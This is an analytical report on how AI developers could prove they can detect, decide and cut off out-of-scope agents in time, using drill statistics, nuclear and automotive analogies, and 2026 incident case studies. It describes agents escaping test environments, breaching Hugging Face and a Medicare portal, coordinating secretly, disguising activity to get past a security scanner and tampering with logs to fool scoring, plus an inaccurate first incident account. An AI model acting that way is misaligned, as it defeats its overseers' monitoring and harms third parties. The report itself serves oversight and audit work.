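The developer has to do four things. It detects that the agent has left its scope, decides that the alert is real and needs a response, acts by cutting off access, and recovers by repairing the damage and making it safe to start again. The first three have to finish before the harm becomes unacceptable:

*detection time + decision time + action time < time to unacceptable harm*

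Car engineers already work to this condition. ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines a fault tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that engineers can definitively record when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgment to decide when the hazardous event begins. An AI developer would have the same difficulty estimating the time to harm, and much less experience to draw on.

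Suppose the developer's agents manage other companies' accounts. An agent that acts outside its scope does £100,000 of damage an hour by corrupting records, so losses would reach the £1.2 million limit after 12 hours. The developer then releases a newer agent that works six times as fast and would do £600,000 of damage an hour if it acted outside its scope.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
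| Detect | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Decide | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Act | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total response | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to unacceptable harm | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Losses when access ends | £1 million | £6 million |
| Result | Passes with 2 hours to spare | Fails by 8 hours |

Quicker decisions wouldn't be enough for the newer agent. Even if staff decided the moment an alert arrived, the response would take seven hours, six to detect the problem and one to cut off access. Six older agents that failed together would do damage as fast as one newer agent, so the developer also has to limit how many agents can fail at once.

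Even the older agent's two spare hours may be too few. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) helps the agency's staff review plants that want to rely on workers operating equipment by hand during a fire. It calls an action feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible. The NRC also wants extra time for problems a demonstration may leave out, such as a locked door, smoke, or a worker uncomfortable in breathing apparatus. If each of the AI developer's steps took 25% longer than planned, the response would take 12.5 hours and the claim would fail.

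The NRC starts timing at the cue that tells workers to act, so it doesn't count the time taken to detect a problem. This is reasonable when the cue is a fire alarm, but an AI agent may give no such cue. OpenAI found that each of a model's steps can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

A developer can also plan in detail how it will make a decision but neglect to plan what it will do next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI at 25% for its escalation procedures because OpenAI's fast-track process set out how leaders would handle an urgent report but not what they would do about the risk.

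Losses can still exceed the limit during recovery, which comes after the deadline. If the older agent's victims needed another 20 hours to restore their records and lost £20,000 an hour, total losses would be £1.4 million even if the developer cut off access on time. Software engineers also count the work of preventing a repeat. *AIR* (2026), which describes an incident response system for AI agents, measures the time it takes to confirm an incident, to contain it and repair the damage, and to write a new rule against it.

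### How the claim expires

The developer's response time depends partly on people, while the time to harm depends mostly on what its agents can do. The claim can therefore become false even if the developer's response stays the same. Suppose the damage an agent can do in an hour doubles every six months. After *t* months, the time to unacceptable harm is 12 × 2^(−*t*/6) hours. It falls to ten hours after about seven weeks, and the claim then fails.

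If the developer halved its response time to five hours, the claim would last about seven and a half months. Each further halving would add another six months. Monitoring software may keep getting faster for years, but a person needs some minimum time to wake up, read an alert and understand it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. In its guide, the NRC likewise accepts that its criteria may not be conclusive when workers have at most tens of minutes to take complex actions. A developer whose staff couldn't respond in time would have to let software cut off access automatically and accept more false alarms.

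The developer should therefore state the models, permissions and number of agents that its 12-hour estimate covers, and make the claim again whenever any of them changes. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a Japanese approach to dependability that could lead a safety case to cover how robust it is to change, how it might detect change, and how its argument would then adapt.

### What has to be true

The claim rests on five premises. One is that the developer can list the kinds of harm even though it can't list their causes. This is fairly plausible for the accounting agent, which could go wrong in too many ways to list, but whose victims would mostly lose money, data or working time. A bank that sets an impact tolerance makes much the same assumption.

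The response also has to work whatever the cause. Nuclear regulators reached this idea after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that, under the earlier procedures, workers had to diagnose the cause of an accident before they could tell which steps to follow. In *Task HF4*, the NRC then set out to give operators procedures for controlling an upset without first diagnosing the event that started it. An AI developer can likewise cut off an agent without knowing whether it misread an instruction, obeyed a hacker or pursued a goal of its own.

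However, *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* raises the concern that different nuclear accidents with similar symptoms can confuse operators and lead to an ineffective response. It proposes working through possible accident sequences to check that the guidance works in each. For the AI developer, one sequence might start with suspicious activity that seems to come from its own agent but comes from a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. Cutting off the developer's agent would not stop that activity. In another, the agent might be halfway through moving a company's records, and stopping it suddenly would do more damage than letting it finish.

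The developer may be able to end access without diagnosing the cause, but it probably needs a diagnosis to recover. When control is lost by accident, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers designed for a quick reset. Against a hostile system, he recommends measures that stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because such a system could leave dormant copies of itself to restart later.

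A failure must not disable the response to it. The NRC requires plants to show that a fire won't damage the equipment and cables workers need to deal with its effects, and plants can't count fire brigade members among the staff for those tasks. An AI developer would have to show that its agents can't alter the monitoring, the logs or the switch that cuts them off, and that the people on call won't all be busy with something else. This is harder than protecting a cable from fire because an agent can look for ways around the protection. In one of OpenAI's cases, a security scanner blocked the model, which then disguised what it was doing and got past the scanner. Gruetzemacher proposes a circuit breaker that disconnects the system by default if anything compromises the breaker. This helps if the breaker fails, but it doesn't stop an agent that never triggers the breaker.

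The developer also has to maintain its capacity to respond under commercial pressure. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, safety monitoring increases the company's use of computing power during development by 20%. The company pays for this every day, while the benefit may come once in several years. A manager could also make less visible cuts, such as leaving a night shift unfilled or making the monitoring less sensitive because staff complain about interruptions, and detection might then take nine hours instead of six. A regulator could ask for the claim to include minimum staffing and monitoring levels, and to lapse if the developer goes below them.

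Finally, the developer must be willing to act. Companies have withdrawn pledges to pause, but they have also accepted delays. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Cutting off one misbehaving agent is a much smaller sacrifice than that, but cutting off a product with a million customers could be a larger one. Willingness matters less if access ends automatically and stays off unless a named person decides to restore it, because reluctant managers would then have to act to keep the agent running.

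All five premises have to be true for the argument to hold. If a regulator gave each a 90% chance of being true and treated them as independent, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%.

### If the list of harms is incomplete

An AI developer could miss a kind of harm just as easily as the insulin pump's manufacturer missed a hazard. Feakins and colleagues say it is currently unclear which hazardous events to identify for a frontier AI system. They add that research on safety cases for AI alignment focuses on catastrophe, although a misaligned model could cause many lesser harms.

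The claim handles unlisted harms better than a hazard log does, because the developer cuts off an agent for leaving its scope, regardless of what harm the agent might cause. The developer couldn't promise to keep an unlisted harm below a limit, but an agent that loses access after ten hours will usually do less damage of any kind than one that runs for a month.

This reply doesn't help with harm that an agent does within its scope. If the developer authorises an agent to advise customers and it gives thousands of them bad advice, the agent has broken no boundary and nobody has a reason to cut it off. The reply doesn't help with slow harms either. Gruetzemacher describes a gradual loss of control in which people depend on AI more each year and lose the skills to manage without it. This process has no first unauthorised action from which to start timing. The developer would need a separate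 argument for each problem. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the writer of a finished safety case must refute every defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The developer will probably have to accept an incomplete list of harms as one such risk.

### Whether this is still resilience

A resilience engineer could object that the developer has replaced adaptation with an emergency stop. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, distinguishes his sense of adaptive capacity from both bouncing back and being robust. This capacity keeps a system functioning when something challenges it, whereas an agent without access doesn't function at all. Provan, Woods and colleagues, in *Safety II professionals*, contrast managing safety through centralised control with "guided adaptability", and a ten-hour deadline with a fixed response looks much more like control.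 Measuring performance against the deadline could even do harm if managers moved their best people from investigating odd behaviour to rehearsing the stop.

Much of this is right. Bloomfield and Rushby call resilience to events that designers didn't plan for "a more formidable challenge" than resilience to those they did. The bounded claim addresses only one part of this harder problem, by letting the developer plan for an agent going outside its scope even when the cause is unknown.

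But the developer can commit to an outcome without specifying the method. Staff who have to end an agent's access within ten hours may still improvise if the usual switch fails, and the commitment gives the company a reason to keep people who can improvise. Stopping can also be a form of adaptation. A developer that shuts down a useful agent to protect its customers' records gives up one goal for a more important one, as Woltjer's controllers do when their display goes black.

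The claim also avoids a dispute over whether resilience is a measurable property. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) finds that the field still has basic shortcomings in defining, modelling and quantifying it. Cooper (2022), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, argues that resilience isn't a property of a system, and that the methods of Safety-II and related schools are all Safety-I. If he is right, the bounded claim is an ordinary safety claim about containing damage. A regulator could accept it as such without taking a side in the dispute.

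### The main reason for safety, or a second line

A developer could base its safety case on the claim, arguing that the system is acceptably safe because staff will stop any failure in time. Or it could argue in the usual way that it has found and controlled the hazards, and add the claim as a backup to answer the defeater that its hazard log may be incomplete.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's model of a dependable system, engineers first try to keep the system working normally. If it enters an error state, they try to return it to normal without losing service. If the error gets worse, they bring the system to a safe state with as little loss as possible, and if that fails they manage the recovery. The balance between these four layers varies from system to system. Under the first option, a developer that relied mainly on cutting off its agents would depend almost entirely on the third layer,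 bringing the system to a safe state, and would largely give up the other three.

Suppose agents leave their scope in a dangerous way 100 times a year, and the developer stops them in time 95% of the time. The five failures a year would exceed the harm limit. If better training and tighter permissions reduced the 100 incidents to two, the same 95% success rate would result in one failure every ten years. That is probably optimistic, because the incidents that good prevention misses may also be the hardest to detect.

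The NRC similarly says that manual actions during a fire are typically less reliable than passive protection such as fire barriers. Plants that rely on workers therefore have to show that the workers' actions are feasible and reliable.

Responding to incidents arguably deserves more weight in AI than in a nuclear plant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people should expect frontier AI to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place, and that planning the response matters particularly where prevention is difficult. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that existing efforts concentrate heavily on prevention. Both are good reasons to build a much stronger capacity to respond, but neither shows that response could replace prevention, because difficulty with prevention doesn't make the response any faster.

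For some harms, the claim can't be the main reason for safety:

- *Harm that nobody can reverse.* Deaths are the clearest case. Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of secret information as another, and a published recipe for a biological weapon would be among the worst examples.
- *Harm that comes too quickly.* If an agent can do unacceptable damage in five minutes, a ten-hour response is useless, and even an automatic one may be too slow.
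- *Harm that removes the means of response.* Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. A response plan can help only with the first, and the second has to be prevented or made recoverable beforehand.

In each of these cases, a quick response may still limit the damage, for instance by stopping an agent that has leaked one secret file before it leaks a thousand. But if leaking even one file is unacceptable, the time to unacceptable harm is close to zero and no response can meet the condition.

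The same agent can therefore need both kinds of argument. If the accounting agent corrupts records that its customers can restore from backups, the losses build up slowly and money can mostly make up for them, so a well-tested response might reasonably be the main reason to accept that risk. If the agent could also publish the home addresses of people hiding from violent partners, the developer would have to argue that it can't access those addresses.

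## What evidence could support the claim?

The developer of the accounting agent promised to end access within ten hours and keep losses below £1.2 million. To support that promise, it could offer a regulator the results of exercises in which staff stop an agent, its own record in real incidents, and signs that it keeps people and computing power in reserve. Exercises are the easiest to arrange and the only ones whose results can be analysed with simple statistics.

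### Thirty clean exercises

Suppose the true chance of failing an exercise is *p*. If the exercises are independent, the chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean record is therefore possible even when *p* is high, but it becomes less likely as the exercises add up. The usual method is to find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, and to rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives the upper bound:

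*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For large *n* this is about 3/*n*.

| Exercises, all passed | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Thirty exercises without a failure would show a success rate of roughly 90%, the score that emergency teams at an American reactor need to keep a green rating. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 such exercises, or almost 25 years at one a month and nearly six years at one a week. A developer would replace its agents many times in either period.

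A single failure in thirty exercises raises the bound from 9.5% to about 14.9%. The developer would presumably also fix whatever went wrong. Finding and fixing problems is the main reason to hold exercises, but each fix changes the response that the developer is trying to measure, so earlier passes no longer count in full. The results are therefore harder to combine as proof when the developer learns a lot from the exercises.

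The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the same four engineers rehearse the same scenario thirty times, their thirty passes provide little more evidence than one, because none of the rehearsals tests them against problems that would defeat them in a different scenario.

Steps that don't need people are much easier to test enough times. A developer can order a test job to stop as often as it likes, and 2,995 stops without a failure would show a failure rate below 0.1%. At 35 seconds each, the time OpenAI gives for its Control Room, these tests would take about 29 hours. But people have to decide whether an alert is real, and if they rehearse this too often, they start to assume that every alert is a drill. If the developer has tested stopping the job 2,995 times and the human decision thirty times, all without a failure, the evidence is still consistent with the whole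 response failing almost one time in ten.

### What a drill leaves out

The exercises also have to be representative, meaning they come from the same mix of events as the real failures will. Nobody knows that mix for an unprecedented event, so the bound applies only to the kinds of scenario that somebody thought of. More exercises of those kinds don't help, because even 299 passes leave the failure rate on other kinds unknown.

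In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board. No alert from OpenAI's monitoring led the company to the agents until after the attack had ended. A drill planned that spring might have begun with an alert that one agent had left its test environment, then tested whether staff could stop the run. That drill would have skipped detection, the step that took longest in the actual incident.

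The drill would also have missed a failure of communication, because few people would think to write a scenario in which another team already has the information the responders need. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July, the security team opened an incident after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service, but the people leading the response didn't know the significance of what their colleagues had seen.

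Real incidents can also happen outside working hours. The service went down on 4 July, a public holiday in the United States. The agents got into Hugging Face on a Saturday, and OpenAI's alert came on the Sunday of the following weekend, at five in the morning in San Francisco. A team that always rehearses on Tuesday afternoons would learn little about how it responds at such times.

Unannounced exercises solve part of this problem. A developer could plant a harmless test agent that leaves its authorised scope, tell nobody on call, and measure the total time from the first unauthorised action until staff have detected it, decided what to do and acted. If the developer chose the times at random, about two in seven exercises would fall on a weekend. A few people would have to know about each exercise so that they could call it off if a real incident began.

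It also helps if outsiders design the exercises. The people who built the monitoring will tend to test what it looks for, and they have an interest in passing. Outsiders have less reason to go easy on the company and may not share its blind spots. Their exercises give a useful failure rate, but only for problems that clever outsiders could think of, while the developer's claim covers problems with any cause.

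OpenAI's plans include some of this. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of its safety policy, assigned one team to manage safety drills. After the July attack, the company said it was adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. A regulator would also want the results: the date of each exercise, who knew about it beforehand, and how long each step took, including in the exercises that went badly.

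### How long OpenAI took in July

Evidence from real incidents avoids the problem of imagined scenarios. The agents first breached Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and the attack lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and announced it on 16 July. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it didn't know which model the attacker had used.

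OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its internal research systems, and at 17:37 responders began to stop the test runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and compared findings with Hugging Face, which had seen some of the same evidence on its own side. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

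OpenAI's monitoring therefore missed the attack but caught later activity by its agents. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai had reported much the same on 24 July in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI said then that their report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't name any.

OpenAI's response time depends heavily on when the clock starts.

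| Clock starts | Time until OpenAI began to stop the runs |
|---|---|
| Alert on 19 July | 5½ hours |
| First confirmed breach of Hugging Face, 11 July | 8½ days |
| Agents back on the internet after a repair, 8 July | Nearly 12 days |
| Agents' first known unauthorised internet access, 26 May | 54 days |

The invented claim about the accounting agent measures response time from the first unauthorised action. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the events in May were a separate incident, but even counting from 8 July, the response took about 28 times as long as the ten hours in that claim. Counting from the alert gives the shortest response time, which is still eleven times the 30 minutes that OpenAI has since given its staff to pause suspicious activity.

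Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the deployed version includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same incident that guided them.

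### Eighty-four days in Australia

In June, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026.

| Australian time | Event |
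|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gains access (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | The agency takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The agency's minister informs the prime minister's office |
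| 24 September | The government's announcement reaches the Australian public |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from the American date. Up to 54 of them passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before emailing the agency, at an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day. The portal's weakness stayed open for 88 days, during which someone with worse intentions could have used it.

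The agency didn't notice the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

OpenAI's first account was also wrong about credentials. In its email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed any. It later said, in a statement partly reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that the model did retrieve credentials, though not patients' records. A regulator who relied on the first account would have judged the incident less serious than it was.

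OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that it had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat. The documents tabled in November let outsiders check the dates, but they don't test the measures. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

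Anthropic has a record similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest of these tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, Reuters reported.

The OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, during a training run. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run, and the company had disclosed the incident by 25 September. This was much faster than in July or in the Medicare case.

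### Did the developers adapt?

These incidents give a regulator plenty of reason to doubt OpenAI's ability to adapt. Hugging Face noticed the July attack first, and OpenAI recognised its own part in it four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI's first repair failed within 47 hours of the rebuilt service starting up, when agents got back on the internet. In September an agent got out again, weeks after the company had announced tighter controls. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI itself concedes early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

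But the company also accepted considerable delays to change course. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that immediately after the July attack it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. In mid-August, many workloads involving Astra, its next major model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems. These delays were in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the September pause in training.

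Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic said in an August post on its alignment and security work that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

These facts are compatible because they concern different abilities. In Hollnagel's terms, the pauses are evidence of responding and learning, while the missed signs are evidence of poor monitoring. A developer with that combination will probably fix its controls after a serious failure, but may take days to notice the next failure. The claim about the accounting agent depends on the developer first detecting a failure and then fixing its controls.

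Both sides can use the September incident. An agent got past the new controls, but this time OpenAI's own monitoring caught it. A regulator would want to know how long detection took from the agent's first unauthorised action.

Also, by the time OpenAI slowed its training, Hugging Face had announced the attack and journalists were writing about it, so we can't tell from the pauses what the company does when nobody else knows. The Medicare case is better evidence on that point, and it is discouraging. OpenAI knew for 29 days that its model had entered a government system and didn't tell the agency. Its leadership also reportedly knew for weeks that its agents had filled a German wiki, and said nothing (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

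The shelved release is the best evidence in the developers' favour. OpenAI was under heavy public pressure at the time, but it acted on its own test results before the model reached the public. A regulator could give more credit for a decision like that than for any pause after a break-in.

### The incidents nobody found

An incident record includes only the incidents that somebody found. OpenAI discovered the June Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the breach might still be unknown, and OpenAI's record would look better.

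Undetected incidents can greatly inflate a measured success rate. Suppose agents leave their scope 20 times in a year. The developer detects eight of these incidents and stops all eight within ten hours, so it records a 100% success rate. The other 12 continue unnoticed for weeks, so the true rate is 40%.

The next year, the developer again has 20 incidents, but its monitoring is better, so it finds 16 and stops 12 of them in time. Its true success rate has risen to 60% (12 of 20), but its recorded rate has fallen to 75% (12 of 16). A regulator who compared only the recorded rates would penalise the developer for improving, and other developers would learn to monitor less closely.

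Detection times for recent incidents will also look short until the slow cases are found, because an incident that takes two months to find can't appear in last month's figures. For example, the Medicare breach happened in June 2026 but could not have been included in an average of OpenAI's detection times calculated that July. A regulator should expect each month's figures to get worse for some time as more incidents are found, and should ask the developer to keep revising them.

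Even a known incident may stay out of the record. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that a wiki full of agents does not clearly fit either category. OpenAI has since published its own reporting framework, which puts cases affecting a third party on a "Slow Track". Delaying publication can be sensible while a weakness is unfixed, but that does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

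Victims may also prefer silence. In the Medicare case, the agency's head of cybersecurity told a minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. He had practical reasons, since the investigation was ongoing, but a regulator who depends on victims to report incidents should expect some of them to want to keep quiet too.

The agents can also damage the record. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, found that the agents in the July attack had tried to tamper with logs to fool the test's scoring. Their investigation involved three people working at OpenAI for only six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, so it left out the warning signs in May and the Medicare breach in June.

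A developer can estimate some of the incidents its monitoring misses by planting test incidents. Suppose it secretly plants 20 harmless violations and the monitoring catches ten. If the same monitoring has found eight real incidents, the developer can roughly estimate that 16 took place. This estimate is probably too low, because the planted violations are designed to be harmless and an agent that hides its actions is harder to catch. But it is still much more useful to a regulator than the number of incidents found alone.

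### When the next agent is better

Even a complete record would describe only past agents. The agents in July were fairly conspicuous. They left messages for one another, and they used one internal service so heavily that it broke down, which led OpenAI to open an incident on 5 July. Hugging Face could reconstruct their attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. A more capable agent might reach the same goal in fewer steps, without breaking anything or writing down its plans where a monitor can read them.

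The developer also has to detect, decide and act quickly enough to stop the harm from becoming unacceptable. In the July attack, the agents needed just under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines. An agent six times as fast would need a little over two hours. OpenAI's response took 5½ hours after an alert, which would have fitted within the 13 hours but not within the two.

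One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, because developers have had more warnings since. But a drop in incidents as agents improve could still be misleading evidence. The developer may have fixed the problem, or the agents may have become better at hiding, and the incident record alone would not show which.

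Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, with current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent such escapes as agents become more capable.

Defences can improve too. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, so that its safeguards grow stronger along with the agents. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the July attack and says the work took hours instead of the usual days. Detection may therefore speed up faster than attacks do, but a regulator shouldn't assume so from incidents involving older agents.

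Some of a developer's past performance should carry over to its next model. Staff who stopped runs promptly last year, with their managers' support, will probably do so again. The monitoring's detection times from last year are much less informative, because the new agent may behave differently. The developer should therefore repeat its exercises with each new model, and the regulator should give those earlier times little weight.

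### Who can stop a run at five on a Sunday morning?

An inspector can check current staffing and authority more easily than past performance. Staffing and authority also matter in situations nobody rehearsed, because an engineer with time to think can use that time on any problem.

Hugging Face needed a reserve of this kind in July. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked their requests for containing real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own computers. They hadn't foreseen the problem, but they had spare machines and people who could change the plan. The company now advises others to have such a model checked and ready before an incident.

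Reserves can exist in the wrong place, as they did at Services Australia. Its cyber security operations centre works around the clock, but OpenAI's email waited almost 36 hours because it had gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day. An inspector who had only confirmed that the centre was open at night would have missed this problem. A better check would have been to send a test report to the public address and time how long it took to reach someone who could act on it.

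At a developer, the inspector could start with the people who receive alerts. Two people who each need half an hour to assess an alert can deal with four an hour. If an incident produces ten in an hour, six will wait, and the next hour's alerts will join them. The developer can show its busiest hours from the past year and say who would help. It should also say what work those people would have to stop, since engineers who are already repairing something else aren't really available.

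The computing power that OpenAI devotes to monitoring is a reasonable sign of commitment, but it is weak evidence of reserves because it is in daily use. Better evidence would be spare computing power that lets the monitoring keep up when the number of agents suddenly doubles.

Authority to stop a run is harder to judge from documents. OpenAI's August report says that staff who receive the most severe alerts can end the experiments concerned, but it also lists deciding who may pause, isolate or restart systems as work still to do. An engineer who isn't sure whether she may stop an expensive run will probably call someone first, and outside working hours that person may not answer.

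An inspector can learn more from the runs that staff stopped by mistake. If staff stopped 12 runs last year and four turned out to be harmless, they evidently feel free to act before they are certain. If every run they stopped was dangerous, they may have excellent judgement or may be waiting for proof. The inspector should ask how the people who stopped the harmless runs were treated, because their colleagues will have noticed.

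## Who could audit the claim, and with what powers?

The ten-hour promise about the accounting agent is specific enough for an outsider to check, and people who supervise banks or reactors would recognise most of the method.

### One exercise, from the first breach to the report

Suppose that in the early hours of Sunday 7 March 2027, an auditor plants a program that behaves like an agent acting outside its authorised scope. (The case and its numbers are invented.) The program opens records in a dummy customer account and starts a copy of itself on a second machine. It is an ordinary script, not an AI model, so it can do only what she has written. Two people at the developer know about the exercise, and neither is on call.

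| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The program opens its first record outside its scope |
| 03:15 | The monitoring software rates it slightly suspicious and adds it to a queue |
| 06:40 | The monitoring software sends an alert |
| 09:30 | The engineer on duty orders an end to its access |
| 09:50 | The program loses its passwords and network connections |
| 11:10 | Staff find and stop the copy on the second machine |

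The developer's incident record runs from 06:40 to 09:50, or 3 hours 10 minutes. The auditor counted from 02:00 to 11:10, as the promise requires, and found that the response took 9 hours 10 minutes. The developer kept its promise, but with six hours less to spare than it had recorded.

The auditor traces the alert through the logs and finds the entry from 03:15, in a queue that nobody reads at weekends. Someone who had read it could have started work nearly three and a half hours earlier. She also compares the logs with the script's record of what it did, because an agent might be able to edit the logs. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat the tools for observing these systems as security-critical.

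She asks the engineer, with no manager in the room, whether he may stop any job himself. The written plan gives that authority to whoever is on duty. He says he would stop a test job at once, but would call the head of sales before cutting off the company's largest customer. Dutch inspectors compare a hospital board's account with the ward's in the same way. Here the comparison has produced a defeater: the decision could take much longer when the agent belongs to an important client.

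The auditor's report should state the capacity she found, which was 9 hours 10 minutes on a Sunday with two engineers on call, and not just that the developer passed. At £100,000 an hour, a real agent would have done about £917,000 of damage in that time. If the hourly damage doubles every six months, as before, the same response will be too slow after about ten weeks, so the finding should lapse on 16 May. It should lapse sooner if the developer releases a faster agent, runs more agents at once or cuts the night shift. She also needs to check a sample of the developer's earlier exercises because, by the formula for clean records, one pass is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%.

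The auditor must be able to act without notice, read complete logs, talk to staff in private and publish the findings. None of the main laws on frontier AI clearly gives an outsider all four powers.

### What European and American law requires

The European Commission has the strongest powers. The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, and to report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

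Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter asks them to keep a risk framework, monitor models after release and make a first report of a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The chapter also provides for outside evaluators, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

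These powers allow much more than checking that a plan exists. But the Act provides for evaluating a *model*, and it is unclear whether the Commission's experts could use that power to test a company's night staff.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline. The law firm Akerman notes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

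California's two auditing laws of September 2026 may increase the supply of competent auditors, but they create little demand for them. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up a way of designating expert auditors, who must be independent of the companies they assess and can't accept fees that depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), though the law gives developers some reason to do so by making an audit relevant evidence if somebody later sues over harm. The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports.

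That incentive isn't trivial. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but only after something has gone wrong.

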